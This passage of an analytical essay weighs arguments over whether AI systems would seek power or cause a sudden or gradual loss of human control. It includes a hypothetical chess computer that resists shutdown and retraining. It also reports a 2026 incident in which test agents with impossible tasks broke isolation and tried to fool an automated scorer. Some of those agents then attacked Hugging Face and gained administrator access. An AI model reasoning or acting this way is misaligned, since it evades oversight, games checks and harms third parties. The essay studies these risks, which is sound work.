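The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that people who fear a takeover project a human appetite for dominance onto machines. In Scientific American, LeCun and Zador offered a biological explanation. Humans descend from often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals dominate others and so reproduce. LeCun and Zador argue that people therefore tend to confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They regard intelligence as an adaptation, like horns or sharp claws, that does not create a wish to rule.

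LeCun and Zador infer that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Some evidence from other intelligent animals supports this. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans don't seek dominance, while the males of both species sometimes fight over mates. Like Shermer, LeCun and Zador expect machines to lack such drives because machines didn't evolve, so machine intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

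*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists a similar claim among the common technical objections to worries about AI, that drives for self-preservation and control won't appear unless somebody programs them in. If that is right, every takeover that involves power-seeking becomes less likely, whether sudden or gradual. Gradual disempowerment would be no less likely, because it involves no power-seeking.

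The animal evidence is good evidence against the view that intelligence alone produces a lust for power. But male elephants fight over something scarce, and testosterone is only the mechanism that evolved to make them compete for it. A machine without any such drive could still compete for scarce things if it had a use for them and could work out that it did.

### From an assigned task to resources

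The standard answer to the sceptics accepts nearly everything they say about evolution. It starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a weak chess program and a world-beating one have the same goal. Bostrom's more exotic examples are counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible. LeCun and Zador come close to this thesis when they say that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They find it comforting that people will choose the goals, but Bostrom is worried because greater intelligence won't correct a bad choice.

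Orthogonality is only about what is possible. A company that trains a system to answer customers' letters is much more likely to get one that answers letters than one that counts sand. Yampolskiy's list also includes the objection that nobody picks an AI at random from the space of all possible minds. The standard answer is therefore worrying in practice only if it holds for ordinary goals as well as bizarre ones.

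Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means are useful for very different final goals. Bostrom named five such means: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. In Russell's example, a machine that has to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if its builders never gave it a survival instinct.

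The AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied the idea to a chess computer, in a story that Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, retell. In this version, with invented numbers, engineers give the computer the goal of winning as many as possible of the 1,000 games on its schedule for the year:

1. On its present hardware it would win 900 games.
2. With ten times the computing power it would win 950, so more hardware is worth 50 wins.
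3. Hardware costs money, so money becomes useful too, even though nobody mentioned money when they set the goal.
4. The engineers plan to switch the computer off after six months, when it will have won 450 games. Staying on is worth another 450.
5. They are also thinking of retraining it to play attractive chess, which would cost it some wins. Judged by its present goal, the retraining is a loss, so preventing it is useful.
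6. People need the same money and electricity for other purposes, and they control the switch.

Omohundro's computer then considers taking over all energy supplies, or killing everyone, as the safest way to reach its goal. These steps require only a functional goal, not malice, fear or ambition. Searle's critics thought such a goal was enough to make a machine dangerous.

To resist being shut down, a chess computer would have to consider actions other than chess moves, which Deep Blue never did. It would also have to care so much more about winning than about its engineers' wishes that those wishes counted for nothing. And resistance would have to be likely enough to succeed. Suppose that obeying gives 450 wins, while resisting gives 900 if it works and none if it fails. If the chance of success is *p*, resisting yields 900*p* wins on average, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.5.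 The same computer with the same goal would obey at 0.4 and resist at 0.6. Years of obedience from a weak system are therefore poor evidence about how a strong one would behave, and the change could come without warning, a point that applies mainly to sudden takeovers.

### Three claims about power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful but separates three claims that people often run together:

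1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control.

The chess example supports the first claim, but it supports the others only if the computer has no goal besides winning. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people would like more money, few would commit a serious crime for it, and hardly anyone would want to rule the world even if they could.

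Thorstad expects machines to have slightly wrong goals, but the case for catastrophe requires badly wrong ones. A system that valued people drinking green tea a little too highly would be misaligned in a strict sense, but nobody should fear it. A dangerous system would give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or value something else so highly that it outweighed the loss of human control.

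Experiments with small systems show two ways in which goals go wrong. In reward misspecification, developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want. One agent, rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the red brick's height when the system released it. It learned to stand the brick on end and let it fall. In goal misgeneralisation, a goal that works well in training works badly elsewhere. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, and cut down whole forests in other environments.

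Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple, and that models trained on human writing show better judgment. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He asked whether it would give every person tumours to speed up the research, as the machine does in a story by Russell. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes such answers as evidence that a capable system won't treat a carelessly worded goal as overriding everything else.

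But a model may fully understand a moral objection and still not act on it. Its answer in a short conversation, where it loses nothing by refusing, is weak evidence of how an agent would act after working on a task for two days without finding a permitted way to finish it.

Thorstad's distinction still makes a takeover less likely, especially a sudden one. A system, or a coalition of them, can't seize control within weeks unless it is willing to take control away from everybody. A gradual takeover can happen with much more modest aims. The loan software might only resist one audit, and the police software might only hold on to a budget. Here the argument from uncertainty is right that the sudden scenario requires more than the gradual one, but the extra requirement concerns how far machines would go, not whether they can have motives at all.

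### Whether random goals favour power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent, which he names Sia, would probably do if people knew nothing about its desires. He questions whether such an agent would need desires and whether training would leave them so unpredictable, but he grants both assumptions to see whether Bostrom's conclusion would follow.

In Gallow's model, a "world" is one way everything could turn out, and Sia's desires are represented by a number for each world. The numbers are drawn at random, independently of one another and with no bias toward any world. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely the act is to produce each world.

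Gallow proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. If Sia can either keep calculating the digits of pi or stop to seize a power station, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. With more than two options, no act can have more than a 50 percent chance of being the best, because it would have to be better than every alternative, and it has only a 50 percent chance of being better than any particular one.

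The options needn't all be equally likely, though. If Sia's desires follow a bell curve, then

spread of an act's expected utility = σ × √(P₁² + P₂² + … )

Here σ is the spread of Sia's desires for single worlds, and P₁, P₂ and so on are the chances that the act leads to each world. An act whose result is certain has a spread of σ, while an act with four equally likely results has half that spread, because good and bad results tend to cancel out. Acts with a wider spread are more often the best available and more often the worst. If Sia can choose among one act whose result is certain and two acts with four equally likely results each, the certain act is best about 40 percent of the time and each of the others about 30 percent.

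So random desires produce a weak preference for leaving less to chance, which is not a preference for power. Gallow points out that Sia can't foresee what it would choose after becoming more intelligent, so improving its own thinking might leave more to chance. If Sia is very disruptive, staying alive might also leave more to chance.

Gallow finds that when Sia makes a series of choices, it is also biased toward keeping its present desires and toward acts that leave it more choices later. To illustrate the second bias, suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on lets Sia choose among three others. If its desires are random, Sia's favourite of the four outcomes is among those three 75 percent of the time. Several theorems about power-seeking, most of them based on work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, rely on the similar idea that most goals favour keeping options open.

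An agent can have more choices without having more power. A robot in a library with a thousand books has more choices than one in a control room with two switches, but only the second can black out a city. In many cases, neither more choices nor more power would help an agent achieve its goal. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would delay the delivery.

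Gallow's results lower the probability of takeover in general, because they remove a reason to think catastrophe is the default outcome. They are less useful for predicting what a real system will do, since random desires represent ignorance and nobody trains a system at random. If a company wants an agent to run a profitable business for a year, money, staff and computers will help, so that goal could favour acquiring resources much more than a random one would. Training on human writing might favour restraint more than a random draw would, as Thorstad argues.

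### Power within reach

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also uses randomly chosen goals but is more sympathetic to convergence. He represents an agent's situation as a tree in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance, and each path ends in a final outcome. He tries to define power so that, for most possible goals, an agent would prefer to have more of it. He partly succeeds, but proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options.

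If one option lets an agent reach every outcome that another does, and more, it is at least as good for any goal. Most real options can't be ranked this way. A fortune and a seat in parliament make different things possible, and nobody can say which gives an agent more power to achieve its goals without knowing what those goals are. In such cases, knowing that power is generally useful doesn't help predict which option an agent will choose.

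Absolute power is different, because it includes every other option. Suppose an agent values each of 100 possible outcomes at random between 0 and 1. In its assigned role it can choose among three of them, while absolute power would let it choose among all 100. There is a 97 percent chance that the best outcome is one it can't reach from its role. On average, the best of three outcomes is worth 0.75 and the best of 100 is worth 0.99. Suppose also that a failed attempt to take absolute power gives the agent a random outcome, worth 0.5 on average. Averaged over all these possible goals, the attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 51 percent.

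These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Tarsney's conclusion that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting absolute or near-absolute power. Bostrom called a similar position a decisive strategic advantage. If such a position ever arises, Tarsney's analysis gives us reason to think a sudden takeover more likely. It gives much weaker support to the prediction that agents will gradually accumulate power over decades, because small gains in power often can't be ranked.

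This only partly offsets Thorstad's distinction, which makes the sudden scenario seem less likely. Tarsney assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, and such an agent could still turn down absolute power if it valued human control highly. His result also doesn't make the position itself any more likely to arise. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe, because removing undesirable tendencies from AI agents may turn out to be easy.

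### Agents that question their goals

The chess computer in Omohundro's story can reason about electricity supplies and its opponents' psychology, but it does not evaluate whether chess is worth the effort. Müller and Cannon think this suggests that the usual argument uses "intelligence" in two senses.

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think each is true on the right reading. But the first is about general intelligence, the kind people have, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

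Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who has to find good ways of carrying out orders, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. A chess computer that starts thinking about its power supply is thinking like the general. They also imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Defenders of the argument suppose it could think that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but could never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. This limit seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

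It isn't entirely arbitrary, because the bank and the off switch affect how many games the program will win. The thought that other things matter more has no such effect, so a program built only to win has no reason to act on it. It might still understand the thought, and use it to predict how people will react to a robbery, for example. It could also consider changing its goal and reject the change because it would then win fewer games. Müller and Cannon discuss a similar reply, that a machine could know what is right and lack any motivation to do it. They answer that anyone who says this needs to argue that it is possible. They may be right that nobody has proved it, but the opposite assumption, that moral knowledge reliably produces moral behaviour, is at least as hard to defend. Many highly intelligent people have had years to reflect on cruel projects and carried on with them.

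Reflection might not be safe for humans either. Müller and Cannon see some arguments that human extinction would be ethically the best outcome. They mention that a superintelligent being might reach this conclusion, though they don't advocate it themselves.

If their objection is sound, it counts mainly against sudden takeover. A system that seizes control within weeks has to deal with laboratories, markets and armies, which requires the broad intelligence that they think brings reflection. But they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage through bad design or bad use. The police software that lowers reported crime without lowering crime is a small example, and a gradual takeover could consist largely of such cases.

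The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen also think a sufficiently intelligent machine could revise its values, but they find this less comforting. In *Existentialist Risk*, a podcast episode with the two of them, Blackman presents their view that an artificial general intelligence would have the intellectual capacities needed for freedom. It would therefore be free to reject the values its makers gave it, which would make it impossible to align its values with ours.

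A machine's ability to give up its original goals doesn't lower the probability of takeover, because it could drop a kind goal as well as a harmful one. Favouring either result would require a further claim about which goals free agents tend to choose. This ability also doesn't clearly make sudden or gradual takeover more likely. If thousands of copies of one system reasoned alike and gave up their original values in the same week, the result could be sudden. If different systems did so at different times, people would have early cases to learn from.

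### The break-in at Hugging Face

Bucket-wearing agents and key collectors are simple systems in simple worlds. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far more capable. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an independent account of their behaviour. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI examining records of the incident, without payment from the company.

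OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program using one particular flaw. According to the test's designers, this was impossible for about 30 to 40 percent of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks often began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

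The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how to fool it. The investigators also had AI tools label the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent.

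| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, so the exact figures may be wrong.

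The agents also wrongly believed that OpenAI was using a scorer that would read their records, so hundreds of them attacked another company to get round a check that didn't exist. This behaviour is hard to describe without functional goals, because the agents were steering toward a passing score as they understood it, and their false belief explains what they did.

The agents' path resembles that of the chess computer. They started with an assigned task and moved on to the scorer, then to information about the scorer, and then to other people's computers. Two thirds of the sample also showed an interest in infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for almost any goal. LeCun and Zador were right that such systems have no evolved drive to dominate, but these agents still took what belonged to others. The incident is evidence against inferring that a system without such a drive won't seek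 power.

#### Survival and conscience

Self-preservation, usually the first example of instrumental convergence, was much less evident. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, or end their own runs, to get information for the others. One agent with a very large budget left worried that stopping early wasn't worthwhile, but agreed after other agents pressed it. A researcher noted that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this. It may also be a result of instrumental reasoning in a large group, since losing one agent can be worthwhile if it advances a goal that many agents share. It would be harder to stop such a group by switching off its members than to stop Russell's coffee machine by switching it off.

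The incident also tests Thorstad's reliance on moral understanding. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was clearly outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, because it judged this to be unwanted contact or manipulation, and the agent that proposed the plan obeyed. But the investigators found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board around the height of the attack quickly joined in.

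So GPT-4o's good answer about cancer research is weaker evidence than Thorstad hoped. He could fairly reply that breaking into a company falls far short of the catastrophic pursuit of power in his third claim, and that the veto and the refusal show some restraint. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, adds in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of their attempts at concealment seem to have been aimed at the automated scorer.

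The evidence has serious limits. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in its analysis, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also couldn't question the research model that did most of the hacking.

The impossible tasks, the shared message board and the training in collaboration all occurred together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the behaviour. An experiment could separate them by giving some agents solvable tasks, cutting others off from the board, and using models without the training. It could also vary how much an agent gains by breaking the rules and how likely it is to succeed, since both should matter if the case for instrumental convergence is right. The investigation's terms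 did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

### Aims that last

One of the investigators, in an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". A reader of the essay suggested that the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete a task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped them do it. Both can be right, because an explanation this simple would apply to a great many tasks.

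Much of what the agents did suggests that they had no aim beyond the test. One agent, which coordinated a significant share of the cheating research, sent others to check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test's target programs. It seemed to lose interest when they found no connection. When Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, some assumed that the service was down and decided to wait. An agent that wanted access for its own sake, or for some long-term plan, would presumably have tried harder to keep it.

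A gradual takeover could happen with aims as narrow as these. Agents that pursue a passing score behave much like police software that pursues low reported crime, and neither has to plan beyond the current assignment. A sudden takeover would be harder with such narrow aims. In the eleven-week scenario, the system has to keep pursuing control through many setbacks, and it has to control people as well as other things. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack within hours during the incident, which is evidence of the speed and coordination a sudden takeover would take, but not evidence that agents would seek that kind of control.

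An aim can also outlast the agent that has it. The agent that set up the message board was running out of budget when another arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The first agent handed over its notes, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of others. The project lasted for days, longer than many of the agents working on it. Developers might also create long-range functional goals on purpose, because customers will pay for agents that can run a project for a year. Such an agent has to keep steering toward the same outcome through interruptions and changes of staff.

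It would be evidence of a more independent aim if an agent gathered resources its present task didn't need, kept them after the task ended, and used them for something else. The investigation can't settle whether anything like this happened. By 13 July the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, but the investigators don't know whether or how the agents used it. The investigation covered nothing after that date, and OpenAI has said that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued.

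## How smaller failures could add up to a loss of control

Even systems with narrow aims could cause people to lose control if there were enough of them and they ran for enough years. Some accounts of how this could happen require machines that can do nearly any job, while others require only careless use of software much like today's. Anyone who favors a gradual account because it avoids hard questions about minds therefore has to specify which one.

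### Damage that builds up

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that AI could cause an existential catastrophe through many smaller disruptions. These would weaken a society's resilience, its capacity to absorb a shock and recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the process to climate change, in which no single emission matters much, and to the build-up of nuclear weapons.

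Her method comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A catastrophe of this kind would develop in four stages:

1. Something small goes wrong. For example, one AI model makes a mistake.
2. The effect spreads, as when other models treat the mistake as a fact.
3. The effect grows, because each system builds on the errors of the last or because the errors circle back to where they began.
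4. The whole system passes a threshold and changes abruptly, like a glass that shatters under rising pressure.

In the decisive scenario, one superintelligent system reaches nearly every part of society, and each gain helps it gain more. In the accumulative scenario, many less capable systems each affect a few parts of society, and the harm comes from how their effects combine.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040 called the "Perfect Storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

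In the story, AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it based on how that person responds. Somebody who has believed one false claim is easier to persuade of the next. Fabricated recordings become so common that sensible public debate is nearly impossible, and people can no longer tell whether a message from a friend is real. Household devices, even mirrors and refrigerators, give criminals a way into people's homes, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

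Mass surveillance has meanwhile spread from authoritarian states to democracies. People censor themselves because somebody may be watching, and AI systems single some of them out unfairly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared, because AI also does the work of maintaining and improving AI. Companies resist the taxes that would pay for a universal basic income, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc with separate financial systems and technical standards.

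Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, unstable financial markets collapse, and riots follow. Years of disinformation keep people from cooperating. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail, and governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and recovery may become impossible.

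The story explains well why the harms together are worse than their sum. A blackout, for example, is more dangerous in a country where nobody believes official announcements. But the story illustrates the hypothesis itself less well. Kasirzadeh holds that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but an attack that cuts off the power on three continents is not modest. Such an attack might ruin a healthy society too, in which case the years of decline explain much less of the collapse than they seem to.

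She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. But the same connections carried vaccines and money, and most economies recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that this is a reason to build better monitoring, and proposes computer simulations as future work. Until such simulations exist, the hypothesis describes one way society could collapse but gives little idea of how likely it is. She claims only that there is no inherent reason to find it less plausible than the decisive view.

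The collapse she describes would also not be a takeover, as defined here, unless AI systems went on to make the important decisions, and by the end of the story hardly anyone or anything is in charge.

### A threshold in numbers

Suppose a country's resilience starts at 100, and the country collapses if its resilience falls to zero. AI-related disruptions remove 10 points a year, and repairs such as new laws, backup systems and retraining restore 6, so resilience falls by 4 points a year. A shock that removes 40 points at the start would leave the country with 60, and it would recover. After fifteen years its resilience would be down to 40, and the same shock would cause it to collapse.

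The disruptions in the fifteenth year are no worse than in any other, though a newspaper looking for the cause of the collapse would blame that year's shock. Small changes in the gap between damage and repair have a large effect on when the collapse comes. With repair at 8 points a year, the country collapses after thirty years, and with repair at 9, after sixty. If repair rises to 10 points a year at the start, resilience stays at 100 and the country never collapses.

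Fixed rates are unrealistic, though. Kasirzadeh expects a society's capacity for self-correction to shrink as damage accumulates, because distracted governments and distrustful citizens are less able to make repairs. But visible damage could also alarm people into doing more. In the table, the annual repair changes by 0.1 points for every point of resilience lost.

| Annual repair | Resilience after 10 years | When a shock of 40 exhausts it |
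|---|---|---|
| Always 6 | 60 | Year 15 |
| 6, falling as damage grows | 36 | Year 10 |
| 6, rising as damage grows | 74 | Never |
| Always 10 | 100 | Never |

If repair increases, resilience falls toward 60 and levels off, because by then the country repairs 10 points a year. The country is worse off than before but can still survive the shock. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a unit for resilience. The example shows that a long list of harms can't establish that a society is heading for collapse, because the outcome also depends on how the society responds.

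### Institutions that no longer need people

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), economies, states and cultures serve people, to the extent that they do, partly because people deliberately control them through votes, strikes and decisions about what to buy. The larger reason, the paper argues, is that these institutions need human work and thought to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

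People can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to be paid, and because customers have earned money through useful work of their own. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI does the work, workers lose most of that pay, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want.

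The argument continues from there:

1. AI becomes a better or cheaper alternative to people in almost every role, including management and government.
2. Companies and states that keep people in those roles lose ground to the ones that don't.
3. People lose their wages, and with them much of their power as consumers, taxpayers and strikers.
4. Institutions then have less reason to meet people's needs, and people have fewer ways of making them do so.
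5. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to regain influence in the others.

A loss of control could happen without any AI system planning it. Each system can do what its owner asked while the combined result moves away from what people want.

For states, the closest precedent is a government funded by oil revenue, which political scientists call a rentier state. They find that such governments can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might also become less responsive. It might also stop depending on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. The precedent has limits, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to run the country, and AI could remove that need.

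The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities. That limit would weaken if AI systems could spread ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The character has done little harm, but it persists partly because machines can easily reproduce it.

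Human influence over the economy might shrink toward nothing even as living standards rise, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing the problem may not be enough to stop it, because every remedy relies on some institution that is under the same pressure. Suppose that a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy things again, but their political position is worse because they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for avoiding this loss of control.

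The weakest step is the second, that institutions which keep people will lose to those that don't. Suppose human review of loans adds 3 percent to a bank's costs. If a country requires the review at all its banks, none is at a disadvantage to the others, but a foreign bank without the requirement can still undercut them. So whether the step holds depends on how much institutions gain by removing people and whether countries can agree on rules. A country could easily forgo a small gain, but it might find it hard to forgo an army that reacts a thousand times faster.

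### Getting what somebody can measure

In the first half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argues that machine learning will widen the gap between how well we can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. This is because it can try enormous numbers of strategies for any goal that somebody can measure over a short period. In his example, trial and error can find a way to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it is easy to check whether he did. It is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants.

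The difference between a goal and its measure matters even when the goal is mundane. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 800 of them. For the same money, its police software can either prevent 50 burglaries, which cuts reports by 40, or make the reporting form so tedious that only 600 victims complete it, which cuts reports by 200. Software that minimises reported burglaries will choose the tedious form, even though it prevents no burglaries.

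Christiano expects the same pattern across society. Companies that maximise profit end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors own more and more on paper, but advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world. Laws come to look as though they address real problems, while people get worse at perceiving those problems.

People can correct such failures for a while. The city could survey residents instead of counting reports, and forbid the software to redesign forms. But the software might then learn to influence the survey. As systems become more complex, people can no longer work out the next correction unaided, so they hand that job to AI systems, which also pursue something measurable. Eventually, large attempts at reform must overcome the combined efforts of millions of systems with simple goals. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when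 everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, since many people really would be getting richer.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano considered a world that had delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI employees. He thought people would then be unable to undo the change, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them. The first reason requires only that people depend on the AI systems. The second requires the systems to be disposed to resist, which raises the previous section's questions about power-seeking again.

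*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that this first story is likely enough to worry about, though it describes its three objections as less than decisive. It points out that the story requires AI to widen the gap between measurable and unmeasurable goals well beyond what human institutions already produce. The right evidence to look for is whether AI would do this. An AI system that could explain Alice's policies to Bob and answer his questions honestly would help with a goal that is hard to measure. If such systems improved as fast as those that game statistics, the gap might not grow.

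### What these accounts assume about minds

None of the accounts requires machines to be phenomenally conscious. They differ in how capable the machines must be and in whether the machines need goals beyond the tasks people assign.

| Account | Consciousness | Human-level ability across most work | Goals of the AI's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated damage (Kasirzadeh) | No | No, though her story includes mass job losses | No, misuse and accidents are enough |
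| Institutions that don't need people (Kulveit and colleagues) | No | Yes, at a competitive price | No, assigned tasks are enough at first |
| Measured goals (Christiano) | No | Partly, since AI must out-reason people about society | No, assigned measures are enough |

In the middle column, the gradual path most clearly shares a premise with the sudden one. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that machines can't act effectively in open-ended situations, companies and ministries will still need people, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument fails at its first step. Doubts that machines can match human intelligence therefore count against both gradual and sudden takeover. The gradual path does require less of machines, because they only have to match people at a competitive price, without far surpassing them or redesigning themselves. It could also happen in part. If AI could do half of all paid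 work, people would lose much of their bargaining power but not all of it.

Whether the machines need goals of their own is a harder question. If every AI system faithfully serves its owner, the likely result is rule by a few very rich people, which is a bad outcome but not an AI takeover. Kulveit and colleagues expect the owners to lose control as well, because AI systems will work too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely. But the lack of supervision would do harm only if the systems' functional goals differed at least slightly from what their owners want. Police software with a badly chosen target meets this condition.

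Other gradual accounts assume much more. In *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Eisenpress (2024) states that companies and political parties could hand power to AI even if it has no feelings or consciousness, and that an open-ended goal such as "increase sales" would be enough. His reason is that AI systems with such goals will seek power and grab resources, as dictators have done by removing one check after another. This argument relies on instrumental convergence, so Thorstad's and Gallow's objections apply to it however long the power-seeking takes.

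Unlike the sudden scenario, Christiano's account also assumes that AI spreads widely through society before it becomes overwhelmingly capable. He accepts that this becomes less likely the faster capability grows, and with a fast enough takeoff he would expect something closer to the sudden scenario. The likelihood of the gradual path therefore depends on how quickly machines could improve one another, even though it doesn't depend on whether they are conscious.

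Kasirzadeh's account comes closest to needing no theory of minds, because a society could corrupt its public debate and neglect its power grid even if its software were no more capable than today's. But hers is also the account that could end without AI in control of anything.

### Jedlička's critique

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the strongest criticism of these scenarios, which is about people rather than machines. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he examines Kasirzadeh's paper and that of Kulveit and colleagues. He welcomes their attention to politics, culture and the economy but thinks they treat technology as what drives everything else.

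First, he argues that every feedback loop in both papers makes the danger worse. For example, companies get richer and buy political influence, which makes them richer still. He finds no negative feedback, in which growing harm provokes a response that slows the harm down. In the threshold example, this would be like considering every kind of repair except the kind that increases with damage.

He also thinks the papers leave out conflict and depict a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and other opponents of AI have held hunger strikes or tried to corrupt training data. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to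 organise than the textile workers were. Jedlička imagines a political struggle between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and people who have lost their jobs or their independence to it.

In such a struggle, people's beliefs can matter more than the facts. A bank fails if enough customers withdraw their savings because they think it is about to fail. Similarly, workers who blame AI for a round of redundancies may organise against it even if the real cause was bad management. Psychology could lead people to defend AI or to resist it. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children became attached within days to robots that couldn't speak, and people who grow up with such companions may defend them. But people who feel that something threatens their freedom often fight to restore that freedom.

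Finally, he objects that the scenarios treat the world as too uniform. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be "global and permanent", but the United States, China and the European Union have very different laws and institutions. Early political decisions can also have lasting effects, as when an 1846 act of Parliament settled which railway gauge Britain would use. Decisions about AI could similarly set countries on separate courses, and some countries might avoid the worst outcomes.

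Jedlička proposes the idea of a "social singularity", a sharp break in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI. It could happen before any such AI exists, and could speed up, redirect or prevent its development. People convinced by a prediction of takeover might therefore help prevent it.

### Resistance and its timing

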